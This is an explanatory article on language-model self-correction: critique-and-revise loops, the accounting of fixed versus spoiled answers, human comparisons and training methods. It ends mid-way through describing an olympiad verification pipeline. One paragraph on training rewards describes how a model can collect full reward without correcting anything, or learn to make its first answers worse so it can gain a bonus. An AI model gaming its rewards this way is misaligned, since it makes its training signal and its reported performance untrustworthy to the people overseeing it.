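# Self-Correction in Language Models With the Same or Different Reasoning Methods

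## How a language model checks and revises its own answer

Self-correction is a language model's attempt to find and fix errors in an answer it has given. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it, and the model will write a review and often a new answer. Models often fail to correct themselves, however, and the new answer may be no better. Researchers disagree partly about how the model does its checking. It may repeat the same reasoning or use a different method, such as putting the answer back into the question to see whether it fits.

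### Writing an answer one piece at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in the question and everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. On a problem that requires reasoning, it usually writes intermediate steps before the answer, and those steps become input for the tokens that follow.

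Most of today's leading systems write strictly from left to right, so a token can influence only the tokens after it, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* The model can write "wait, that is wrong" after a mistake, but it cannot delete the mistake, which stays in view while it writes the rest. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of the design, since a small early error may shift every later step. Text diffusion models can change earlier tokens because they redraft a whole block several times. When Engels and colleagues asked one to give the number of perfect squares between 400 and 800 before its reasoning, its draft answer was 9 for a while, then changed to the correct 8 once the reasoning below had taken shape.

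Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed for the whole trip is 40 km/h, because it covers 120 km in three hours. If a language model starts by adding the two speeds and halving the sum, it is likely to continue with the wrong answer, 45 km/h, and then write a closing sentence that confirms it.

### The solve, critique and revise loop

The simplest way to get a model to revise its answer is to prompt it three times. The first prompt contains the question. The second shows the model its own answer and asks for criticism. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used wordings such as "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." The third prompt repeats the question and includes the criticism. The model is the solver when it produces an answer and the checker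 when it judges one, though a different model can be the checker.

Some versions are shorter. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, skipped the separate critique for logic formulas and word games and kept it for harder reasoning benchmarks. Other set-ups ask the checker only whether to keep or change the answer. Huang and colleagues coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model has only the question and its own output to work with. The term excludes running code or submitting a proof to a proof checker, because both bring in outside evidence.

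Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer, often run something like this loop without a second prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point where one of eight such models reached a candidate answer to a mathematics problem and then kept reasoning. More than 90% of the further stretches of reasoning left the candidate unchanged. These checks may still be useful, because a correct candidate should be confirmed. But usually less than 2% of the stretches turned a wrong candidate into a right one.

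### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A successful correction involves up to three separate steps. In the car problem, the model detects the error by noticing that 45 cannot be right, locates it by identifying the line that averages the speeds, and repairs it by replacing that line with a correct one and carrying the change through to the end. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that psychologists who study how people revise their work already separate detection from correction. The distinction also matters for models.

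Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They gave five models written solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and asked for the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, answered correctly for about 53% of the solutions. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake in its own solution was and had it redo the solution from that step. It fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step.

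Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on school word problems and found that models can repair errors they do not detect. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and repaired 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and repaired 29%. This is probably because, as Li also suggests, a model told to check its work partly just solves the problem again, and the second attempt is sometimes right even if the model never identified the error. Correcting a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model found its mistake.

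Locating an error accurately helps a model repair it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, built a loop in which the model writes one labelled step at a time, judges the result, identifies the first faulty step, cuts the solution back to just before it and continues from there. When the cut removed every faulty step, the new attempt succeeded two to four times as often as when a faulty step survived. Marking suspect words and letting the model rewrite freely helps less. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repaired 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspect words. An inaccurate location can be worse than none. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both repaired fewer errors when given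 their own guesses about where the error lay.

### The four outcomes and the break-even ratio

A revision can leave a right answer right, turn a right answer wrong, turn a wrong answer right, or leave a wrong answer wrong. Only the two changes of state affect accuracy, and they pull in opposite directions. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

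accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) presented an early version of this split. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the split is exact accounting and involves no theory, so it holds for any set of questions once someone has counted the four outcomes.

Revision can lower accuracy even when it fixes a higher percentage of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its revisions spoil 4% of the right answers and fix 15% of the wrong ones. It loses 32 right answers and gains 30, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.798.

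Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)f exceeds ah, or equivalently if f/h exceeds a/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy, f/h must exceed 4, and the model above reaches only 3.75. At 95% it must exceed 19, so a checker that spoils more than one in nineteen right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. The rates that Tyen and colleagues measured on shuffled objects would raise a model that starts at 50% to 68.6%, but would lower one that starts at 99% to 92.8%.

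In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the outcomes for 29 models with public weights. Three of the results, from school word problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), illustrate the ratio.

| Model and test | First accuracy a | Spoiled h | Fixed f | f/h | Threshold a/(1 − a) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
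| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |

The two Llama models correct the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changes a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gains 25 points because it started with so few right answers. Olmo corrects a smaller share of its wrong answers than either Llama model, but does better overall than the larger one because it keeps more of its right answers.

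Accuracy totals from before and after revision don't show how many answers a model fixed and how many it spoiled. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculates that the model could have fixed none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions moved only from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though about a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong.

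If h and f stay the same from round to round, repeating the loop moves accuracy towards f/(f + h), whatever the starting accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for single questions. With the rates in the worked example, the limit is about 79%, so a model that starts at 80% would slowly lose accuracy and one that starts at 50% would gain a lot. A single round also raises accuracy only if the model starts below the limit. When Samanta and colleagues let models judge their own work, the loop spoiled 10.9% of right answers on average and fixed 6.2% of wrong ones. Those rates would help only a model whose first answers were less than about 36% accurate. In practice, the rates also change from round to round, and in those experiments the models became worse at recognising right answers in the later rounds.

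The values of h and f also depend on how the instruction to revise is worded. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral wording lowered it least, and the more forceful wordings added more spoiled answers than repairs. Some apparent repairs correct only the format of a reply, not the reasoning. A scoring program marks a reply wrong if it cannot find the answer because of bad formatting, so a second pass that only puts the number in the expected place counts as a fix. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates format effects from changes of content.

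### What a check can share with the answer

A check can resemble the work it is checking in its context, its wording, its method or the model that carries it out.

Context is the text the model sees as it checks. In the ordinary loop, this includes the first solution with all its steps. A fresh context is a new conversation without the model's earlier reasoning, though it may include the finished answer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, then compared reviews in a fresh context with reviews in the old conversation. Fresh-context reviews did better than second reviews in the old conversation, but the two also differed in review language, so the fresh context may not explain the whole gap. Song's corrected figures no longer show that a fresh-context review beats a single review in the old conversation.

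The wording of a request is easy to confuse with method, which is the way a problem is solved or tested. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 does not count as a different approach. Annotators who applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions agreed on 80% of them, so it is usable but leaves some cases unclear. A method can also be a way of testing a finished answer, such as substituting it back into the problem.

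A model can also answer the same question several times, each time in a fresh context, and take the most common answer. This is called a majority vote over samples, or self-consistency. The samples come from the same model and the same wording, with no prompting to use different methods. Self-consistency is not self-correction, because no sample reviews another, but it is the natural alternative to compare it with. One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model, so an equal-compute comparison uses a vote over three samples. Huang and colleagues found that such a vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

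The car problem shows how the choice of method can affect a check. The first answer, 45 km/h, came from averaging 30 and 60. A same-method check repeats the kind of reasoning that produced the answer, so the model averages the speeds again, gets 45 and accepts the wrong answer. This false acceptance can still happen with a fresh context or a reworded prompt if the model averages the speeds again. A majority vote over nine samples will also return 45 if all nine do the same.

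Substituting the answer of 45 km/h back into the problem shows that it is wrong. At that speed, the whole 120 km trip would take 2 hours 40 minutes, but the way out took two hours and the way back took one, for a total of three. This check doesn't show which line was wrong or what the answer should be. Decomposition, which splits the problem into parts, gives the correct answer. The first leg takes two hours and the second takes one, so the trip covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The two methods overlap, since the substitution check also had to work out the time for each leg.

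If the model misreads the return speed as 50 km/h, decomposition gives two hours out and 1 hour 12 minutes back, so 120 km in 3.2 hours, or 37.5 km/h. Substitution confirms this, because 120 km at 37.5 km/h takes 3.2 hours. A short program would also print 37.5. The sound methods all give the same wrong answer because they start from the same misread speed. Averaging the two speeds, the unsound method, happens to give (30 + 50)/2 = 40, the correct answer to the original question, but a checker that relied on agreement among methods would reject it.

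Only rereading the question can expose that kind of error, and it may not be rare. When Li had the three models label their own mistakes, GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, attributed only 22% to calculation and 44% to setting up or interpreting the problem. These percentages are rough because the models did the labeling themselves and DeepSeek made just 30 errors.

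## The case that a second pass with the same method repeats the error

A model that averages 30 and 60 to get 45 km/h may well average them again when a user asks it to check. Some researchers think this is what usually happens, so that asking a model to go back over its own reasoning should rarely help. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model got the question wrong because it tends to handle that question in a faulty way.
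2. The second pass draws on the same tendency, because the same model applies the same method to the same question.
3. The second pass receives no new information about the right answer.

The shared tendency would explain why an error comes back, and the lack of new information would explain why accuracy does not rise even when the model changes its answers.

### The 2023 experiments

By early 2023, Kim and colleagues had reported that self-correction produced gains of about 7% on the school word problems of GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues pointed out that these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model tried again only when its answer was wrong, so revision could never spoil a right one. On a multiple-choice test, even picking another option at random would raise the score under this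 rule. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key and had the models critique and revise their answers for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered every question in both tests, and the other models answered samples of 200.

| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one round | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one round | After two |
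|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every score fell, though how far depended on the wording of the request. When the prompt asked Llama-2 to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped only to 58.0% after one round, but no wording tested raised accuracy. The suggested explanation is that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives the best answer it can. A request for criticism adds no useful information about the question and may pull the model away from that answer.

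They also found other explanations for two gains that earlier researchers had credited to self-correction. The first came from multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine samples reached 88.2%. The second came from a writing task in which the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt hadn't made clear that the text must include all of them, so the feedback added this requirement. When Huang and colleagues stated it in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

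These results are good evidence that the loop didn't help, but weaker evidence that it repeated errors. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA in one round, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. A model with a fixed way of handling each question would have kept them. Pressure from the prompt seems a better explanation, since the prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some.

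Revision also does not always lower accuracy. In Zhang's larger survey, it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. These counts are rough because the procedure varied between models and some runs cut the reasoning short.

### A comparison with human revisers

Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same two-pass task. In the first pass, a person or model answers a question. In the second, the reviser sees the question again with an earlier answer and decides whether to keep or change that answer. The earlier answer may be the reviser's own or someone else's, and people and models also revise each other's answers. They get no other help in either pass.

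Five models took part in three tasks, along with crowdworkers who had no special expertise, usually three to five per question. In the first task, the reviser read 908 film reviews and guessed each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The second used MalAlgoQA, which has 709 mathematics questions, each with four candidate explanations. The third used TISER, which has 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The table gives scores before and after revision. Film ratings are scored by mean squared error, so lower is better for that task.

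| Reviser | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (accuracy) | TISER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
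| Human average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. The models all got worse at film ratings, and their other scores barely moved.

Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times with the earlier answer and ten times without it to see whether it made a difference. All five models did significantly worse at rating films when they saw the earlier answer. On MalAlgoQA, four showed no significant difference and Claude did worse, at 80.9% against 82.9%. On TISER, Claude did better, at 54.8% against 53.0%, a gain of only four or five questions out of 250. That gain was significant by Tao and colleagues' own test (p = 0.002), although they write that no model gained significantly over answering afresh. Revising was about as good as answering again from scratch on the two reasoning tasks, which is why they call it "conditioned re-generation."

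Two newer models gave similar results on MalAlgoQA, averaged over five runs. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, a loss of about three questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, a loss of about eight.

The quality of the earlier answers didn't explain the failures, since people fixed at least as many answers as they spoiled from almost every source. Models usually made each other's film ratings worse. They improved the human ratings, but those were less accurate, so moving them towards a model's usual rating helped. On MalAlgoQA, only DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model, was good at revising most of the others' answers. The models' revised explanations also moved closer to the average of their fresh explanations, while people's moved slightly away from the average of theirs. These results fit the idea that a model reverts to its usual answers when it revises.

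A side experiment by Tao and colleagues gives more direct evidence of such habits. They told the models which of their MalAlgoQA answers were wrong. A model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three options would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 41.3% of the time, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral Large was right only 17.1% of the time and Llama 16.8%. Those two models must often have repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong, or else chosen another wrong one more often than guessing would.

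The experiment is still a poor test of same-method checking in mathematics. In MalAlgoQA, the model sees an answer that may be wrong and picks the explanation that leads to it, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. The second prompt also describes the earlier answer as another annotator's and invites the revising model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

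The reply format may matter even more. It puts the answer first and a comment of one or two sentences after it. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it replies, but the other four models had to answer before writing any reasoning, so their second pass involved very little extra work on the problem.

### Whether a second pass needs new information

Tao and colleagues explain their results with information theory. Let x be the question, y\* the right answer, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ the first and second answers. They define the gain from revision as the conditional mutual information

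I(y\*; ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁)

This gain is the amount by which ŷ₂ reduces uncertainty about y\* for an ideal observer who already knows x and ŷ₁. It can't be negative, because that observer can ignore a useless answer. Yet the reported gains on film ratings are negative for all five models.

The reason is that they compute something else. If a share p₁ of a model's runs is right before revision and p₂ after, their estimate for a multiple-choice question is

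log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁

A model that is right in eight of ten runs before revision and seven after has a gain of log₂(0.7/0.8), or about −0.19 bits. For film ratings, Tao and colleagues use half the logarithm of the old error divided by the new one. Claude's error rose from 1.594 to 2.058, which gives about −0.18 bits. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers only restate accuracy and error on another scale. A negative gain means that the second answers were worse, but it isn't separate evidence that a lack of information made them worse.

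The definition has a deeper problem when applied to mathematics. The question "Which two primes multiply to 8,633?" already fixes its answer, 89 and 97, so an ideal observer who knows the question has no uncertainty left to reduce. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero whether the second answer is right or wrong. It is also zero for the first answer, so if a lack of new information made checking useless, it would make solving the problem useless too.

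Real reasoners don't know everything that follows from what they have read. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the amount of information in data depends on what the observer can compute, and computation can create more of it. In Shannon's standard theory, by contrast, processing data can never add information about its source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar case for observers with limited computing power, and *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) concludes that whether computation increases information depends on who uses the result.

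Models can improve a lot without outside help. Stav and colleagues asked models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then to revise their answers. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. The second pass gave the models no new information, since the formula already determines which values work. But it may have led them to change method, because testing a set of values is much easier than finding one that works. The human results also count against the premise, since Tao and colleagues' annotators improved without new information.

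The premise is stronger when the answer depends on information that is in neither the question nor the model. Rereading won't reveal a date that the model never learned. A film review doesn't completely determine the rating either, which limits how well anyone can guess it. But the models hadn't reached that limit, because the three best human annotators got their error down to 1.205 from the same reviews, while no model got below 1.594.

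### How often the same error comes back

If faulty tendencies cause most errors, wrong answers should often stay the same after revision. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) checked this in *MatSciBench* on 1,025 textbook problems in materials science. They ran the same three-prompt loop as Huang and colleagues on five models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better.

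The final scores imply that the models corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and made about 10% of their right ones wrong. The first rate was 1.4 times the second, but it needed to be about 2.1 times the second for accuracy to stay the same.

Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were unchanged and 28.1% changed to a different wrong answer. In another 9.8%, the review step identified the wrong problem. By the same estimate, nearly half of all the original errors were repeated unchanged. The models may have accepted what they had already written, so this repetition doesn't show that they worked through the problem again and made the same mistake.

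When a right answer became wrong, it was usually (69.6% of the time) because the model wrongly criticized sound work and then changed it. Zhang and colleagues note that in this field, checking a solution often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it. A model that doesn't know which formula applies is unlikely to judge reliably whether it used the right one.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether a second attempt fails in the same way as the first. They asked eight models to invent trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying questions from published tests. Three of the eight also judged the results. The model that wrote the questions then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, reasoned incorrectly that it wasn't in the published tests,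 and chose it again on the second try with the same justification.

Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% fell into the same category of failure as the first attempt. Because a few categories accounted for most failures, shuffling the failures at random would have produced a match 74.7% of the time, only about 11 points lower. The share of valid questions also rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. This wasn't intrinsic self-correction, because the judges had told the models which questions failed. Just asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Weatherhead and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the improvement came from having another try, and their figures support that interpretation.

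Reasoning models check their work as they go, but they have similar problems. *FoE* (2026) found that their self-reflection corrects very few errors. When the researchers inserted a hint that something was wrong, Qwen3-8B made fewer real corrections in its later solutions than in its first. It mostly changed nothing or made what the researchers call "fake" corrections.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), reasoning models often noticed a problem but didn't work out its cause or change their approach. One of them, QwQ, fixed none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. The researchers then took 62 errors that QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 had failed to fix and prompted the models to look for a cause, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy. The models then corrected some of them, so they can fix at least some errors that survive ordinary reflection.

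### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but that their remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to correct. When a weak model makes an arithmetic slip, a second pass might catch it. Strong models rarely make such slips, so a larger share of their errors come from misunderstanding the problem, and a second pass is likely to repeat the misunderstanding. If this is right, the argument that a second pass repeats the error would apply to a growing share of errors as models improve.

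The main evidence comes from 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. After one revision, DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 27% and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29% of much larger numbers of errors. The difference could easily be chance. If DeepSeek fixed errors at the same rate as the other two, it would fix five or fewer out of 30 about one time in eight.

The models differ more clearly after repeated revision. Over up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 reached 68%, Claude 61%, and DeepSeek 20%. Even with 30 errors, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. But Li uses each model's highest rate from any round, which is closer to counting successful retries than to measuring the accuracy of a finished procedure.

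A simpler explanation than depth is that a model with 94% accuracy has only the hardest problems left to fail on, so its errors should be harder to fix. A few mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since revision can't repair an answer that was already right. The MatSciBench results also don't fit a simple division between easily fixed arithmetic slips and persistent misunderstandings. Of the successful corrections there, 25.1% fixed a calculation, while 68% fixed a wrong formula, a conceptual error or a misreading.

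In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same error. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples were all wrong in the same way. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, as Li's proposal predicts. These errors also seem to be specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

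Those were short factual questions, however, and results may differ for long reasoning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) drew at least 30 samples per question and separated errors that stay the same from errors that vary between attempts. On questions where models reasoned for longer, variation accounted for more of the error. A long solution has more steps where an error can occur, so a strong model working on a hard problem may still make many errors that it wouldn't repeat.

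### Which errors the argument covers

The argument depends on errors that recur when the model solves the problem again from scratch. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) offers a practical way to identify them, developed for choosing training examples. The method samples a model several times on each problem. An error is "stubborn" if at least 60% of the answers are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones agree. It is "inconsistent" if at least 60% of the answers are wrong but the wrong ones agree less than that. It is "sporadic" if fewer than 60% of the answers are wrong.

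The argument works well for consistent errors, if the second pass uses the same method. A model that wrongly averages the speeds in all nine attempts will almost certainly do so in a tenth. When the error is inconsistent, a second attempt is still likely to be wrong, but often in a different way, and the disagreement is at least a sign of a problem.

A sporadic error may be only a slip. Suppose a model solves a certain problem correctly in 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent. If the first answer is wrong, repeating the same method gives the right answer 80% of the time. But if the first answer is right, repeating the method spoils it 20% of the time. A model that always keeps its second answer therefore ends up where it started:

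0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8

Repeating the method can expose a slip, but accuracy rises only if the model can tell which of the two answers is better, or if it makes more attempts and chooses the most common answer. This would explain why Tao and colleagues found so little change on MalAlgoQA, even if many of the errors there were slips.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In the usual self-correction loop, the model's earlier answer stays in its context, which could turn a one-off error into a repeated one. A fresh context removes that influence, though a model can still accept its own error. Training can also change how a model revises, so that its second pass no longer follows the patterns that produced its first.

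A model that keeps making the same error may still be able to reach the right answer with a different method. Zhu and colleagues measure what happens when a model keeps solving a problem in its usual way, so their results don't rule this out. The model that averages the speeds every time, for example, might still get 40 km/h by decomposing the problem.

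## The case that a model can find and fix its own errors

A model can check a finished answer without solving the question again, and checking is often easier than answering. Researchers who defend self-correction rely on this difference. They also argue that developers can train a model to check its work, and they cite systems in which one model both writes and checks proofs and reaches medal standard in mathematics contests. They think self-correction failed in the 2023 experiments because the models hadn't been trained to check their work and the questions were about as hard to check as to answer.

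### Why checking can be easier than solving

The difference between finding an answer and checking one is clearest in logic formulas. To solve "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", a solver has to find true-or-false values that make all three parts true. A formula with 50 variables has about a million billion combinations of values, and no known method is fast on every formula. Checking one combination takes a single pass through the parts. If A and C are true and B is false, all three parts hold. If A is true and C is false, the second part fails, so the answer is wrong and the repair can start there.

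A right answer passes every part, so the checker also has a good reason to leave it alone. Stav and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows how often revision spoiled right answers and fixed wrong ones, first on logic formulas and then on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for the formulas and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

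| Model | Formulas: spoiled | Formulas: fixed | Exam: spoiled | Exam: fixed | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.1% | 50% | 63% | 10% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 68% | 63% | 17% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 58% | 52% | 19% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

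Every model improved on both tests, but only the formula test gives clear evidence of correction. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and their scores rose because they had so few right answers to lose. A model that abandons most of its right answers can't be recognising them, so those gains look more like the result of answering again than of correcting errors.

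Stav and colleagues also looked at BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision rose with both ratings (rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning). On tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films, results barely improved or got worse. All these comparisons use a single first answer as the baseline, so they don't show that revision beats a majority vote with the same number of calls.

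Proofs are also easier to check than to write. Writing one may take an unusual idea, while a reader only has to check that each line follows from the lines before it, and can reject the proof after finding one bad line. Accepting a proof is harder than rejecting one, because every line must hold and the reader must notice any case the proof leaves out. Many questions in materials science have no comparably easy way to check an answer.

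### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model to imitate corrected solutions tends to work poorly, according to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). The mistakes in the examples differ from the model's own, and the model may settle into a fixed habit instead of learning when to revise. The researchers' alternative, SCoRe, applies reinforcement learning to the model's own attempts.

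Such training has the model answer a question, then prompts it to revise its answer. A program compares the revised answer with an answer key and gives a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over many questions, training makes the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards more likely. Only training uses the answer key, so the trained model's revisions still count as intrinsic self-correction.

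If only the second answer is rewarded, a model can earn full reward without correcting anything, by answering correctly at first and then repeating that answer. A bonus for improvement gives corrections a higher reward. Suppose a correct second answer earns one point, and the trainer adds half a point when it improves on the first answer and subtracts half a point when it is worse. Fixing a wrong answer then scores 1.5, keeping a right one scores 1, leaving a wrong one scores 0, and replacing a right one with a wrong one scores -0.5. Because the model now scores highest when its first answer is wrong and its second is right, the trainer must also stop the first answers from getting worse.

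The 2026 method works on single steps and has two stages. The first uses about 10,000 examples, each with the correct beginning of a solution, a right next step and a wrong one, and makes the right step more likely. In the second stage, the wrong step is already in the text. From 8,416 examples, the model learns to prefer a continuation c, which flags the error and supplies the right step, over w, which carries on with the faulty solution. Training minimises

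−log σ(β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(w)/π₀(w)])

Here π(c) is the probability that the model in training gives to c, and π₀(c) is the probability that a frozen copy gives to it. The constant β sets the strength of the preference, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as c becomes more likely relative to w. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, though the model learns from fixed pairs of examples rather than from rewards for new attempts.

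In one test question, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean a school's 80 classrooms, each of which takes 15 minutes. The task is to find what percentage of the day goes to cleaning. The untrained model divided the total cleaning time by the length of one day, got 250%, flagged this as impossible and then repeated the same calculation. A trained version also got 250% and at first misidentified the faulty step, but then divided the 20 hours of cleaning by the 40 hours in all five days and answered 50%.

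Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.7 points on GSM8K. On questions from Chinese university entrance exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 68.3%, but the first stage alone, which does not teach correction, had already brought it to 67.0%.

Flagging more errors didn't guarantee better answers either. A Llama model trained with an earlier method, S²R, flagged 54.6% of its wrong steps, compared with 33.2% for the new method, but scored lower on MATH (48.7% versus 51.0%). A model that flags more steps may also revise more correct ones.

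### The 2025 olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, and contestants must write full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the problems to general-purpose models without web search, code or other tools. One model played every role:

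1. It writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and asks for an honest partial result if the model can't find a complete proof.
2. It reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, it grades the solution step by step and writes a bug report, without repairing anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete.
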